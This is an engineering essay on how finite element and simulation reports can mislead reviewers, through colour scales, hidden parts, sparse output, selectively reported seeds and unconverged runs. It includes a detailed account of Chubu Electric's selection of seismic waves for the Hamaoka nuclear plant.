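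Some checks need the mid-surface (membrane) stress, which Ansys plots under the setting "Middle (Membrane)". If the solver saved no mid-surface results, the program displays the average of top and bottom instead. While the metal is elastic, that average is the same 40 MPa. But if one face has yielded at 250 MPa in tension and the other at 250 MPa in compression, the average is zero, regardless of the actual mid-surface stress. Bending stresses can also cancel in the program's "elemental mean" display, which averages over both faces when the position is set to "Top/Bottom", even though the word "middle" appears nowhere in the settings.

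Hiding a part can remove the highest stress from a plot. An analyst may hide a steel pin to give a clear view of the lug around it. If the lug peaks at 180 MPa and the pin at 410 MPa, the plot shows a safe lug and omits the more highly stressed pin. A legend that covers only the visible parts then stops at 180 MPa. Leaving out a load case can have the same effect. A corner may reach 220 MPa under the vertical load and 270 MPa under the sideways load. If the allowable stress lies between those values, a plot of the vertical load alone shows the corner passing.

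The plotted quantity may also be the wrong one for the material. Von Mises stress suits ductile metals, but a brittle material such as a ceramic tends to crack when the largest tensile stress in it reaches its tensile strength. Suppose the three principal stresses at a point in a ceramic part are 210, 180 and 150 MPa, all tensile, and the tensile strength is 200 MPa. The part has probably cracked at that point, but the plot shows a von Mises stress of only 52 MPa, about a quarter of the tensile strength, because von Mises stress depends only on the differences between the principal stresses.

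### Colour scales

In the plotting program that *HAVAPlot* (2026) describes, the colour scale covers the range of the data unless the user sets other limits, and a series of levels divides it into bands. Ten equal bands from 0 to 1,000 MPa are each 100 MPa wide, so 210 and 290 MPa get the same colour. If the limit is 250 MPa, 210 passes and 290 is 16 per cent over. Every value in the plot is correct, but the reader can't tell which areas of that colour are within the limit. Ten equal bands from 0 to 500 MPa would put a boundary at 250 MPa.

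This can happen unintentionally, because one very high value, perhaps at a singular corner, is enough to stretch an automatic scale. *Plate Element Usage Guidelines*, from the structural software maker FORUM8, gives the example of a loaded square plate resting on two opposite edges. The shear force peaks at 10.4 kN/m at an edge, but after averaging within each element the highest value is 2.67 kN/m. On a ten-band scale from zero to 10.4 kN/m, everything up to 2.67 kN/m would fall into the lowest three colours, and most of the plate would look almost uniform.

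Bands needn't be equally wide, either. When a user sets the levels by hand, the *HAVAPlot* program gives each band an equal share of the colours, whatever its width. With levels at 0, 100, 400, 500 and then every 100 up to 1,200 MPa, all stresses between 100 and 400 MPa would have the second of ten colours, usually a reassuring blue. The legend would show this correctly, but a reader who looked only at the colours would miss it.

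Setting the top of the scale below the true maximum clips the plot. If the scale ends at 250 MPa and the program has no separate colour for higher values, 251 and 900 MPa appear in the same red. A reader may also mistake 250 MPa, the top value in the legend, for the highest stress in the part. Clipping at the stress limit can be useful because it shows the whole overstressed region, but it misleads when the report leaves out the true maximum.

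On a logarithmic scale, each band covers a constant ratio instead of a constant difference. Nine bands from 1 to 1,000 MPa each span a factor of about 2.15, and one of them runs from 215 to 464 MPa. A stress of 230 MPa, just under the 250 MPa limit, then gets the same colour as one of 460 MPa, which is 84 per cent over. Logarithmic scales suit quantities that vary by factors of thousands, such as the number of load cycles before a part cracks. For stress near a limit, they assign most of the colours to values too low to be a concern.

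### Peaks between saved outputs

A crash simulation may advance in steps of about a microsecond, but the program saves results far less often. If a model has a million shell elements and the program saves six stress components on both faces of each element, it writes 12 million numbers each time it saves, or 48 MB at four bytes per number. Saving every 5 ms over a 200 ms crash takes about 2 GB, and saving every 0.4 ms takes about 24 GB.

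Suppose the stress in a part rises and falls as half a sine wave lasting 2 ms, from 11 to 13 ms after impact. The program saves results every 5 ms, so it records zero stress at both 10 ms and 15 ms. The solver computed the peak, but the result file does not contain it. If the pulse were equally likely to start at any moment, the chance of a saved output falling within it would be 2 in 5, and the chance of a reading within 10 per cent of the peak would be about 11 per cent. Saving every 0.4 ms would guarantee a reading within 5 per cent of the peak.

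Analysts can avoid storing most of the data by saving results for a few important points at short intervals and for the whole model at long ones. Some solvers can also keep a running maximum for every element, which records the peak wherever it occurs, but not when it occurs unless the solver stores the time too.

Filtering does change the numbers, but crash analysts have a good reason to do it. Contact between parts and the vibration of small elements add rapid spikes to a computed acceleration, and many of these carry no useful information about the car. But a filter can't distinguish a numerical spike from a real, brief impact. Suppose the 2 ms pulse is an acceleration that peaks at 100 g, and the analyst smooths it with a moving average. A 1 ms window gives a peak of 90 g, and a 5 ms window gives 25 g. If the limit is 80 g, the design fails with the 1 ms window and passes with the 5 ms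 window.

The area under the pulse stays the same in both cases, so the change in speed, about 1.2 m/s, is still right. Heavy filtering therefore doesn't harm a plot of the car's overall deceleration, although it makes the peak meaningless. Crash engineers generally use standard filters instead of a moving average. SAE J211, the usual standard for crash-test measurements, defines several filter classes. Class 60 cuts off at about 100 Hz and class 1000 at about 1,650 Hz, so class 60 would remove most of a 2 ms pulse and class 1000 would leave nearly all of it. Readers can judge how much a filter has removed if the report names its class. A comparison with a physical test is fair only if both curves have gone through the same filter.

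A program that saves only some of its time steps has to filter the signal before it discards the rest. Saving every 5 ms gives 200 samples a second, and at that rate a 190 Hz vibration looks like a slow 10 Hz swing. No later filter can separate this false swing from a real one.

### What people find in colour plots

The experiment closest to an engineering review comes from medicine. Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, used simulations of blood flow in real patients' coronary arteries. Dangerous deposits are more likely to form where the blood exerts unusually low shear stress on the artery wall. The task was to find every such region, which is much like looking for overstress, except that the stress of concern is low rather than high.

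Twenty-one Harvard medical students each marked the regions in six images, after practising on two others. Specialists had prepared the answer key. Every student saw both rotatable 3D models and flat diagrams with the arteries laid out as a tree. About half the students had a rainbow colour scale, and the others had a diverging scale that ran from red through a pale middle to black. The students found 77 per cent of the regions in the flat diagrams and 56 per cent in the 3D models. The group with the diverging scale found about 47 per cent more regions than the rainbow group in the flat diagrams, and about 82 per cent more in the 3D models.

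Harvard Gazette's *A better view of heart disease* (2011) reports an improvement in accuracy from 39 to 91 per cent "in a clinical setting". The participants were in fact students at a laptop, and the figures compare the 3D rainbow model with the new flat diagram, so they combine two changes. Together with the percentages from the experiment, they imply roughly the following:

| Regions found | Rainbow scale | Diverging scale |
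|---|---|---|
| 3D model | 39% | about 71% |
| Flat diagram | about 62% | 91% |

Changing only the colours therefore helped more than changing only the view. Each colour group had about ten students, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Nearly all the mistakes were missed regions, with six false alarms across the whole study. Students who used the rainbow scale were about as confident that they had found everything as those who used the other scale, so a reviewer's confidence that they have checked a plot thoroughly is poor evidence that nothing was missed. In 3D, the students found fewer regions in the more complicated arteries, and Borkin and colleagues observed that the students had trouble remembering which parts they had already searched.

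It is less clear that the rainbow itself was to blame. The pale middle of the diverging scale lay at the border between low and normal stress, and red drew attention to the dangerous values. In earlier interviews, doctors pointed out that a rainbow scale had red at the harmless end and suggested reversing it. Part of the diverging scale's advantage may therefore have come from matching the colours to the decision. Nine of the ten people interviewed still liked the rainbow best.

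Rainbow scales have long been the default. *Default Color Map*, from the makers of the widely used plotting program ParaView, describes a published review in which almost every program examined, including ParaView, used one unless the user changed it. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, object that uneven colour gradients distort the data. A rainbow changes quickly in some places and slowly in others, so equal steps in stress don't look equal. Crameri and colleagues also object to red–green scales, which can be hard to read for the roughly one man in twelve who has some form of colour blindness. Their paper is a guide to choosing colours and doesn't measure how often readers misread plots.

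Later experiments complicate the advice. In *Rainbow Colormaps*, Reda showed people on a crowdsourcing site six colour plots at a time and asked which one did not belong. One of the six had a different overall distribution, and another differed only in small, faint, bean-shaped features. When the plots used the common rainbow scale called jet, 87.2 per cent of the answers that picked either of these chose the overall difference. With shades of a single blue, 50.2 per cent did. But people picked one of the two odd plots more often with the colourful scales, so the blue wasn't simply better.

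Reda's result suggests that a rainbow plot makes a local feature, such as a small overstress beside a fillet, easier to overlook. The comparison is limited because the beans were deliberately faint, whereas a stress peak can be several times higher than its surroundings. In a further experiment, people could switch between the blue scale and a blue–orange one. Those who frequently switched answered 63.7 per cent of questions correctly, against 38.3 per cent for those who rarely or never did. Participants chose whether to switch, and the frequent switchers also spent longer on each question, so effort may explain some of the gap. However, both groups did about equally well on questions that tested attention.

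Colour bands are not necessarily a fault either. In *Evaluating the Impact of Binning 2D Scalar Fields*, Padilla, Quinan and colleagues (2016) showed five groups of about 100 people the same grey height map, with continuous shading for one group and bands of different widths for the other four. Continuous shading was never clearly the most accurate. When people clicked on the highest point, the average error was 4.93 on a 100-point scale with continuous shading and 3.25 with the widest bands. When they compared the average heights of two areas, the widest bands did worst, with 63 per cent correct against 86 per cent for continuous shading. Broad bands can therefore help someone looking for a peak, provided that a boundary lies at the limit.

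The calculated evenness of a colour scale is also an imperfect guide to what people detect. Ware, Turton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring and Modeling the Feature Detection Threshold Functions of Colormaps*, found that a standard formula for colour differences did not predict which features people could see, and that it gave too much weight to hue differences for small features. For the separate task of reading off values, *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2026) used a computer model of a reader who matches each colour to the legend. Grey did poorly because neighbouring shades are hard to tell apart, and a scale with many distinct colours did best. This result still needs to be tested on people.

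### Leaving the analyst free to choose

Requiring the same plots from everyone, with automatic scales and fixed sections, would make some reports worse. In FORUM8's plate, most of the colours in the automatic scale are taken up by a peak at the edge, and the guidelines suggest a user-defined legend as one fix. They also warn that the program's summary tables include such peaks, which designers should not use directly. The block with the passage needs a section that no general rule would specify, and the analyst is most likely to know where it should go. The colour experiments also support allowing different scales, since these bring out different features.

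A better approach is to let analysts choose the views but require a few facts beside them. The easiest to provide is the highest value in the whole model and its location, for example "300 MPa at the passage wall, load case 2". This reveals a maximum that a badly placed section, a hidden pin, a wide colour band or a clipped scale would conceal. The line should also name the quantity and the shell surface, because a program that searches only the mid-surface will report 40 MPa for the bent plate, which is correct only for that surface. If the maximum is at a singular corner, the analyst can say so and add the highest value outside that region.

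The scale should have a boundary at the allowable value, with a distinct colour above it. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2024) argue in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* that hues placed on key values can act as a "color ruler". This would let engineers keep the bright colours they like. But a single boundary in MPa fails when the model contains materials with different limits. If the colours are set for steel at 250 MPa, a stress of 200 MPa looks safe in an aluminium part whose limit is 150 MPa.

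Plotting the stress as a fraction of the local limit solves this, and the same plot can cover all the load cases:

$$R(x) = \max_k \frac{\sigma_k(x)}{\sigma_{allow}(x)}$$

At each point $x$, the program divides the highest stress $\sigma_k$ from any load case $k$ by the material's limit there, and the point fails if the ratio is above 1. Engineers call a plot of this ratio an envelope. It covers only the listed load cases, so if two loads can act together, their combination needs its own entry. For example, two loads that separately cause 150 and 140 MPa of tension at the same point give an envelope stress of 150 MPa, although together they cause 290 MPa.

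None of these remedies lets a reviewer look somewhere the analyst didn't think of. To do that, the reviewer needs the full field, which is the results at every node or element. For the jet engine bracket discussed earlier, that is about 264,000 values and would take about 1 MB. The reviewer can then move the section, bring back the hidden pin, switch to the top face of the shell and try a second colour scale. A peak that fell between two saved outputs will still be missing, and someone has to rerun the model with a shorter output interval to find it.

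## Runs left out of the report

A complete result file covers only one run, so a reviewer who studies all of it may not learn that the analyst ran the same model nineteen more times and reported only the best result. The reported run can be genuine, correctly plotted and easy to repeat, and still give a false impression of the design.

### How often a bad design passes

Some simulations give a different result each time because they use random numbers, for example to represent the scatter in a material's strength, the small dents in a thin shell or the shaking of the ground. The result then depends on the seed, which is the starting number for these draws. Suppose the peak stress in a part varies between runs with a mean of 250 MPa and a standard deviation of 15 MPa, and the limit is 230 MPa. The design is inadequate, since a typical run exceeds the limit by 20 MPa. But the limit is only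 20/15 = 1.33 standard deviations below the mean, so if the results are normally distributed, about 9 per cent of runs fall below it.

Call this chance $p$. A single run exceeds the limit with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent runs all exceed it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one of them passes is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p$ = 0.09 and $N$ = 20, this gives $1 - 0.91^{20} \approx 0.85$. An inadequate design with a 9 per cent chance of passing each run therefore has an 85 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 runs. With eight runs, the chance is already above 50 per cent. The lowest of 20 results will be about 222 MPa on average, so the report may even show a small margin.

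The number of runs also determines how strong a pass is as evidence. A good part with the same scatter as this bad one might have an average peak stress of 210 MPa. In a single run, the good part passes 91 per cent of the time and the bad part 9 per cent, so the good part is ten times as likely to pass. If the analyst takes the best of 20 runs, the good part is almost certain to pass, but the bad part also passes 85 per cent of the time. The good part is then only about 1.2 times as likely to pass, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from a pass, even though the report could be identical to one based on a single run.

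This can happen without intent. An analyst who stops at the first pass, sincerely believing that something was wrong with the earlier runs, has the same 85 per cent chance of approving the bad part within 20 attempts. The chance is higher if the analyst studies each failure and adjusts the model in a favourable direction, because the later runs are no longer random. Runs that share most of their random draws tend to pass or fail together, which keeps the chance closer to 9 per cent.

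If the analyst reports all 20 results, the reviewer would expect about 18 of them to be over the limit. The mean may not be the right figure to compare with the limit, since half of all runs are worse. A cautious engineer might use the stress that 95 per cent of runs stay below, which is about 275 MPa here. Either rule is defensible if the analyst chose it before the first run. A register of every run would let the reviewer confirm $N$.

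### Runs that stop early

A report can leave out runs that stopped because of a typing error, as explained in the first section, but a run that stops partway through loading needs more attention.

In a nonlinear analysis, the stiffness of the structure changes as it deforms, so the solver applies the load in steps. At each step it estimates the displacements, calculates the internal forces they would cause, compares these with the applied load and corrects the estimate. If the difference doesn't shrink to almost nothing, the run has failed to converge. The cause may be numerical, such as a step that was too large, a badly distorted element, or two surfaces that keep switching between touching and not touching. It may also be physical, as when a structure is about to buckle and has no equilibrium nearby for the solver to find.

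A small frame shows how easily an analyst can lose the second kind of failure. Two steel tubes lean against each other like a very flat roof. Each spans $b$ = 1 m, and they meet $h$ = 50 mm above their supports. Each tube has a cross-section $A$ of 100 mm² and a stiffness $E$ of 210 GPa. For such a shallow frame, the load needed to push the peak down by a distance $w$ is

$$P_{load} = \frac{EA}{b^3}\, w\,(h-w)(2h-w)$$

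The load rises at first, but the tubes lose leverage as they flatten, so it reaches a maximum of about 1,010 N when the peak of the frame has dropped 21 mm. Under any greater load, the frame snaps through and hangs upside down. Just before that, the stress in the tubes is 175 MPa, well below a limit of 250 MPa.

Suppose the frame has to carry 1,200 N and the solver applies the load in steps of 100 N. The run converges at 1,000 N, with a stress of 160 MPa, but fails to converge at 1,100 N. An analyst who takes this for a numerical problem may switch to a linear analysis, which ignores the frame's change of shape under load. That run finishes at once and gives 120 MPa at the full 1,200 N, less than half the stress limit. The input file matches the report, and anyone who reruns it will get 120 MPa without seeing the signs of collapse, which appeared only in the abandoned run.

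The analyst can usually tell the two causes apart. With smaller steps, a numerical failure often disappears or moves to another load, while the frame would still fail just above 1,010 N. The analyst can also prescribe the movement of the peak instead of the load on it. The solver can then follow the frame past its highest load as the load falls.

A report should therefore mention every run that failed to converge within the design load, the load at which it stopped and the evidence for the cause. If there is no such evidence, the analyst should say so. Under the working rule from the first section, an omitted result counts as decision-changing if it breaks the limit. That rule doesn't quite cover this case, because the failed run may have no stress above the limit. But a reviewer who knew that the model had not carried its full load would be unlikely to approve the design without asking why.

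### Meshes, seeds and load cases

Runs that finish can be harder to judge, because the analyst could have reported the result of any of them. A finer mesh normally gives a more accurate result, so the results from a series of meshes are not random draws, and the formula above does not apply to them. The reviewer needs to see the whole series, as with the six bracket meshes in the first section.

No random seed is more accurate than another, so an analyst has no engineering reason to prefer one seed's result. The report should always give the number of seeds and the spread of the results, even if every run passed, because the spread shows how close the design may come to failing.

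A part has to survive all of its load cases. A bracket that passes three and fails the fourth has failed, whatever the average over the four. If the analyst dropped a load case because it cannot occur in service, the report should state this, since the reviewer may know of a situation in which it can.

A large project may involve hundreds of exploratory runs, and describing each one would make the important ones hard to find. A count of runs by outcome is usually enough. For example, the team might report that it started 412 runs, of which 37 stopped on input errors, 6 failed to converge, and 369 finished, 14 of them with results above the limit. It then has to explain only the 6 that failed to converge and the 14 above the limit.

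### The rule that Chubu Electric described

The Hamaoka case is the most fully documented example of hidden selection among simulation runs. The Hamaoka nuclear plant belongs to Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest electricity company, and stands on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Seismologists expect a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, and the plant lies in the area where it would start. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that the company shut down all the plant's reactors in 2011 at the government's request, after the Fukushima disaster. It applied for safety reviews of unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015, the first step towards restarting them.

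Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had to approve a design basis ground motion, which is the strongest shaking that engineers must assume at the site. Engineers use it as the load in all later checks on buildings, pipes and equipment. If it is too weak, those checks will be wrong even if the engineers make no mistakes in them.

Nobody has recorded these earthquakes, so Chubu Electric had contractors simulate them. The main source for what happened is the company's interim report to the authorities, *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), dated 31 March. The contractors used the stochastic Green's function method, which builds a large earthquake by adding up many small ones from patches of the fault. Random numbers determine the timing of the waves in each small earthquake and the point in each patch from which they spread, so different random seeds produce different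 ground motions from the same fault.

Engineers compare ground motions by their response spectra. A response spectrum shows how strongly a ground motion would shake simple oscillators with different natural periods. The oscillators respond differently to the same motion, as low and tall buildings do in an earthquake.

At a review meeting in January 2019, the company told the NRA that for each earthquake scenario it would simulate 20 ground motions with different random numbers and average their spectra. It would then choose the motion whose spectrum was closest to that average as the "representative wave", based on the sum of the differences in the north–south, east–west and vertical directions. In all, it presented 225 representative waves for different faults, rupture starting points and assumptions about the source.

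The rule leaves no room for choice, which makes it sound reassuring. Kamisawa Chihiro, who writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, considers even the stated rule too rough for judging a nuclear plant. Kamisawa's *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026) is also one of the few clear English accounts of what the company did instead.

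### Method 1: many sets, one chosen

By about 2012 at the latest, staff were having many sets of 20 waves made for a single scenario. In a typical case, a contractor combined ten starting values for the rupture with ten for the small earthquakes, which gave 100 sets and 2,000 waves. Each set had a different average and a wave closest to it. Someone at the company then looked at the 100 candidates and chose a set. The number of sets ranged from 10 to 200 in the cases that Chubu Electric could trace.

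The company presented the chosen set as if it were the only one, and the review documents did not state how many sets it had generated. A reviewer who received those 20 waves could recalculate the average, confirm that the representative wave was the closest to it and find no error. Repeating the runs with the same seeds would reproduce the same 20 waves. Only runs with new seeds might have raised doubt.

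The contractors' reports left out the results for waves that Chubu Electric did not choose. The company writes that it therefore cannot reconstruct how staff actually chose the waves.

### Method 2: the wave first, then the other nineteen

Method 2 began in 2018, after the regulator, the NRA, asked for more severe assumptions. At a meeting on 11 May, the NRA told the company to include an earthquake on the A-17 fault, close to the plant, and to assume that nearby earthquakes could begin at a shallower depth. The company changed the minimum depth from 8 km to 5 km, and the contractors had to repeat the calculations.

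In interviews, staff gave the following account of how they chose waves for the A-17 fault and one other group of faults near the site. They first checked the representative waves of perhaps 100 sets and found none that suited them. They then put the data for all 2,000 waves into an Excel spreadsheet and picked out those that stayed within Ss-D, the design spectrum the company had already obtained by another method. They plotted these waves and chose one. Finally, they searched the 2,000 waves for 19 others that would make the chosen wave the closest to the average of the 20.

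For earthquakes that spread from the boundary between two tectonic plates to other faults, staff expected very strong shaking, so they did not try Method 1. They kept waves that exceeded Ss-D by no more than a set factor, for example 1.1, and picked a suitable one. Before making the choice final, they checked it with the colleagues responsible for the earthquake design of the buildings and equipment. The designers could therefore influence which shaking the company used to test their design.

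An example with invented numbers shows why Method 2 is so much more powerful. Suppose the peak accelerations of single waves average 1,000 gal (one gal is 1 cm/s²) with a standard deviation of 150 gal. The average of 20 random waves varies far less, with a standard deviation of $150/\sqrt{20} \approx 34$ gal. Making 100 sets and choosing the one with the lowest average gives about 916 gal, 8 per cent below the true mean. Choosing the lowest 20 of all 2,000 waves gives a set that averages about 600 gal, so a wave near 600 gal is in fact the closest to the average of its set.

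Real ground motions have to match at about a hundred periods and in three directions, so a representative wave can be well below its set's average at the one period that matters for a particular building. Method 1 could therefore achieve more than 8 per cent. Method 2 may have achieved less than 40 per cent, because staff wanted a wave that fitted the design spectrum and were not necessarily looking for the weakest one.

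Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that the NRA's secretariat inspected the company and found that the selection usually involved more than 1,000 waves and in some cases nearly 30,000. If only one wave in a thousand is very mild, the formula from the start of this section gives a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one such wave among 20 and a 63 per cent chance among 1,000. Among 30,000, finding one is practically certain.

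In the terms of the first section, Method 1 is selective reporting combined with a false description of the procedure. All the waves were real, but the company left out the other sets. Method 2 is closer to fabrication. Each of the 20 waves came from a genuine run, but the company presented them as a random sample when no random draw had produced that set or its average. *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (Jiji Press, 2026) quotes the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, who did not make this distinction and called the affair "a fabrication of screening data".

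### From 108 cases to 208

In March 2026 the company sorted its 225 cases by what the contractors' reports showed:

| Company's classification, March 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Method 1 | at least 105 |
| Method 2 | at least 3 |
| Not yet possible to determine | 77 |
| Other | 40 |
| Total | 225 |

Staff had said in interviews that they used Method 2 in 80 cases, in 2018 and 2019. Three of these were confirmed. The other 77 cannot all be undetermined cases, although there are also 77 of those, because at least three of the undetermined cases date from the 2012 financial year, long before Method 2 existed. If the interviews were accurate, the company must have classified some Method 2 cases as Method 1 or "other".

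The "other" group consists of 40 cases in which staff tied the random numbers to those of a related scenario. In 31 cases, they chose the wave with the same random numbers as the related scenario's representative wave. In the remaining nine, they made a single set of waves with the related scenario's random numbers and chose the wave closest to the set's average. Keeping the random part the same helps an engineer see how much stronger the shaking becomes when one assumption about the fault changes, and Chubu Electric gives roughly this explanation. But this was not the rule the company had described to the NRA, and if someone had picked the first wave because it was mild, that choice would affect every scenario tied to it. In one of the 40 cases, staff had also replaced one of the 20 waves so that the representative wave would be closest to the average.

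In September an independent committee of outside lawyers appointed by the company found improper conduct in at least 208 of the 225 cases. The committee had too little material to judge the other 17, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

The two counts are compatible. The company had confirmed 108 cases and left 117 as undetermined or "other". If the committee accepted the 108, it must have added 100 of the 117, including at least 60 of the 77 undetermined cases and at least 23 of the 40 "other" ones. Some of the increase presumably comes from new evidence, since the committee had five more months. Some probably also comes from a wider definition, because the committee counted false explanations and concealment, whereas the company had counted only cases it could assign to one of the two methods. A wave tied to a related scenario fits neither method, but describing it to the regulator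 as the closest to the average of 20 random waves could still be a false explanation.

### How the selection came to light

Objections inside the company began as early as August 2018, when someone in the nuclear civil engineering department pointed out that the review documents did not explain how staff chose the representative waves. Colleagues later questioned Method 2 several times and argued that the documents should describe what the department actually did. Chubu Electric admits that nobody corrected the documents. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports the committee's finding that senior managers also dismissed concerns whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021.

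The company had checks that should have caught this. In June 2018, after the NRA complained that the documents repeatedly lacked necessary evidence, it had appointed an experienced engineer from outside the ground motion team to review them. But no rule required the person who approved the documents to check whether the team had acted on the engineer's comments. The company also did not apply its procedures for controlling design work, because it regarded the ground motion as an input to design rather than part of it. The team gave its contractors instructions in meetings and e-mails, and the few people who chose the waves did not write down their reasons.

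The NRA did not discover the selection during its years of technical review, and in September 2023 it approved the company's figure of 1,200 gal. In February 2025 it received a tip that the company "may have used data different from what was presented", an NRA official told AFP in a story carried by Energy Daily.

The NRA contacted the company on 15 May 2025 and held a first meeting six days later. After that meeting, staff told the president that they could answer the questions on technical grounds. Two more meetings followed, in July and September. At the fourth, on 30 October, the NRA asked for the originals of the contracts that showed what the company had told its contractors to do, and of the contractors' reports on the selection.

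This request succeeded where the explanations had not, because the reports described many sets of 20 waves, one of which the company had chosen, and recorded that waves had been swapped in some cases. In late November the department told the company's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation for the NRA. A few days later it also reported Method 2. The company informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026, and the NRA suspended its review.

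The NRA's secretariat later found that the company had gathered and rewritten data after the questions began in May 2025, affecting 69 of the 225 cases. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up. The inspectors also found that the company had kept almost no records from when it set the ground motion, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

After the disclosure, Chubu Electric looked for similar cases in the rest of its application for unit 4. Staff checked about 44,000 pages of review documents and about 78,000 pages of supporting evidence. By March 2026 they had found no other mismatch, but a second group had not yet repeated part of the check. Comparing documents can only reveal choices that somebody wrote down. Chubu Electric concedes that the search could miss some misconduct and that it might need to question staff as well.

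Strengthening a plant against weaker shaking costs less and takes less time. The committee found that top managers had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the team over delays, but it did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation. Wakasugi, a software engineer who read the committee's report, notes that it refers to the department's own "justification theory". Wakasugi's *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (2026) also lists among the causes work too specialised for others to check and a review system in which misconduct was hard to detect. The people doing the hidden selection may have seen it as technical judgement, especially as they thought the rule they had announced gave unnecessarily severe results. That would explain the practice's persistence better than greed alone, but not why the documents described a different method.

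On 14 September 2026, the company published the committee's report and announced it would withdraw its applications for units 3 and 4. President Kingo Hayashi and chairman Satoru Katsuno said they would resign. The NRA's secretariat said no operator had previously withdrawn such an application because of its own fraud, Jiji Press reported in *Chubu Electric in Tough Spot after N-Plant Data Fraud*.

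On 26 November the company submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) lists some of the penalties. The company asked Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct took place, to return half of six months' pay. A former head of the nuclear civil engineering department is to return half of two years' salary. Hayashi received no penalty, because the company had not confirmed any direct involvement.

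### Whether the ground motion was too low

The effect on the design basis ground motion has not been established. In its March report, Chubu Electric said it could not yet confirm how the selection had affected the results or what a proper calculation would give. The findings the press reported in September cover how staff chose the waves but include no corrected value.

The selection probably understated the ground motion, though it is less clear by how much. Staff using Method 2 searched for waves that stayed within or near the design spectrum, which would tend to exclude the strongest shaking. Jiji Press' *浜岡原発、想定地震を過小評価か* reports that Tetsuya Toyota, the head of the company's nuclear division, said in January that there had probably been an intention to keep the ground motion small.

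However, the approved figure of 1,200 gal came from a design spectrum, not from the manipulated waves. Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の基準地震動について* (2024), a summary of the approved ground motions, shows that the figure for units 1 to 4 came from the spectrum Ss-D. The company derived this spectrum, without random waves, from formulas that relate shaking to an earthquake's size and distance. The simulated fault waves for these units reached 1,173 gal, about 2 per cent less.

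An honest recalculation might therefore leave the 1,200 gal figure unchanged. But the figure would be too low if properly selected waves exceeded it, and Method 2 was a way of avoiding such waves. Kamisawa suggests, only as a guess, that staff wanted to keep the simulated shaking from going far above 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 gal vertically. This agrees with the steps that staff described. Peak acceleration is also only one point on the spectrum, so a wave can stay below 1,200 gal and still shake a pipe or a building more strongly than Ss-D does at that structure's natural period.

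To settle the question, someone would have to simulate the scenarios again and follow the stated rule, without choosing among sets. The company says it will reapply after its reforms, and the NRA's review would then start over.

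## Results that do not match the submitted input files

A rerun would have reproduced the waves that Chubu Electric chose to show, but other reports contain numbers that the delivered model does not produce. A reviewer can't use such a report to judge the delivered model, because the report describes some other model or none. The mismatch doesn't prove that the design is unsafe, since the delivered model may give a lower stress than the report.

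### Causes and the traces they leave

The most common innocent cause is probably a late change. An analyst runs the model, writes the report, and then thins a plate from 12 to 10 mm because the client wants to save weight. The stresses in the report are then for a thicker plate than the one in the delivered file. Solvers usually log the date of the run, the number of nodes and elements, and the total mass, which can be compared with the delivered file. If the plate consists of shell elements, the counts stay the same, since thickness is only a number attached to each element, but the plate's mass falls by a sixth. A change of shape normally alters the counts too. Time stamps are weaker evidence, because copying a file can give it a new date and anyone can set a computer's clock back.

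Some solvers also accept settings from a command line or script at run time, and these override the values in the input file. An analyst may enter a load factor of 0.6 for a quick test and forget about it. The delivered file still contains the full load, so reading it won't reveal the reduction. The reviewer needs the input echo, the part of the log where the solver lists the data it used, and the total applied load that follows it.

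Software makers correct errors and change default settings between releases, so one file can give different results in two versions of a solver. The log normally begins with a version string (a release number and often a build date), which the reviewer can compare with the version that the report names. An old version can be a hazard in itself. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) passes on a concern that such software may be giving unsafe results. (CROSS is a British scheme through which engineers report safety problems.)

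Many finite element programs don't track units, so the analyst has to. Suppose the solver outputs a peak stress of 40 thousand pounds per square inch, and someone copies the 40 into a column headed "MPa". The real stress is 276 MPa, which exceeds a limit of 250 MPa, but the table shows 40. With this kind of error, the ratio of real to reported stress is the same in every row, here 6.9. Ratios of 9.81, 25.4 or 1,000 are just as easy to recognise as unit errors.

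A hand-edited table tends to be wrong in only some rows. If the analyst changes 271 MPa to 217, the next column may still give the stress as 1.08 times the limit, although 217 MPa is 0.87 times the limit. Load combinations provide another check in a linear analysis, where stresses are proportional to loads. If the stress in one direction at a node is 60 MPa under the structure's own weight and 90 MPa under a crowd, then a combination of 1.35 times the first load and 1.5 times the second must give 216 MPa. Von Mises stresses don't add this way, so the check needs the separate stress components.

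A report may combine the input pages of one run with the result pages of another. Any quantity that appears in both sets of pages then has two values, one from each run, and the run times or job numbers at the top of the pages may differ between the sets.

Finally, someone can make a plot in image software without running a solver. The highest value in its legend may not appear in the result table. It may show 40 elements along an edge where the input file has 60, or a lopsided stress pattern in a part whose shape, supports and load are all symmetrical. A careful forger can avoid these mistakes, so a plot without them may still be fabricated.

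### A missing 30 kN

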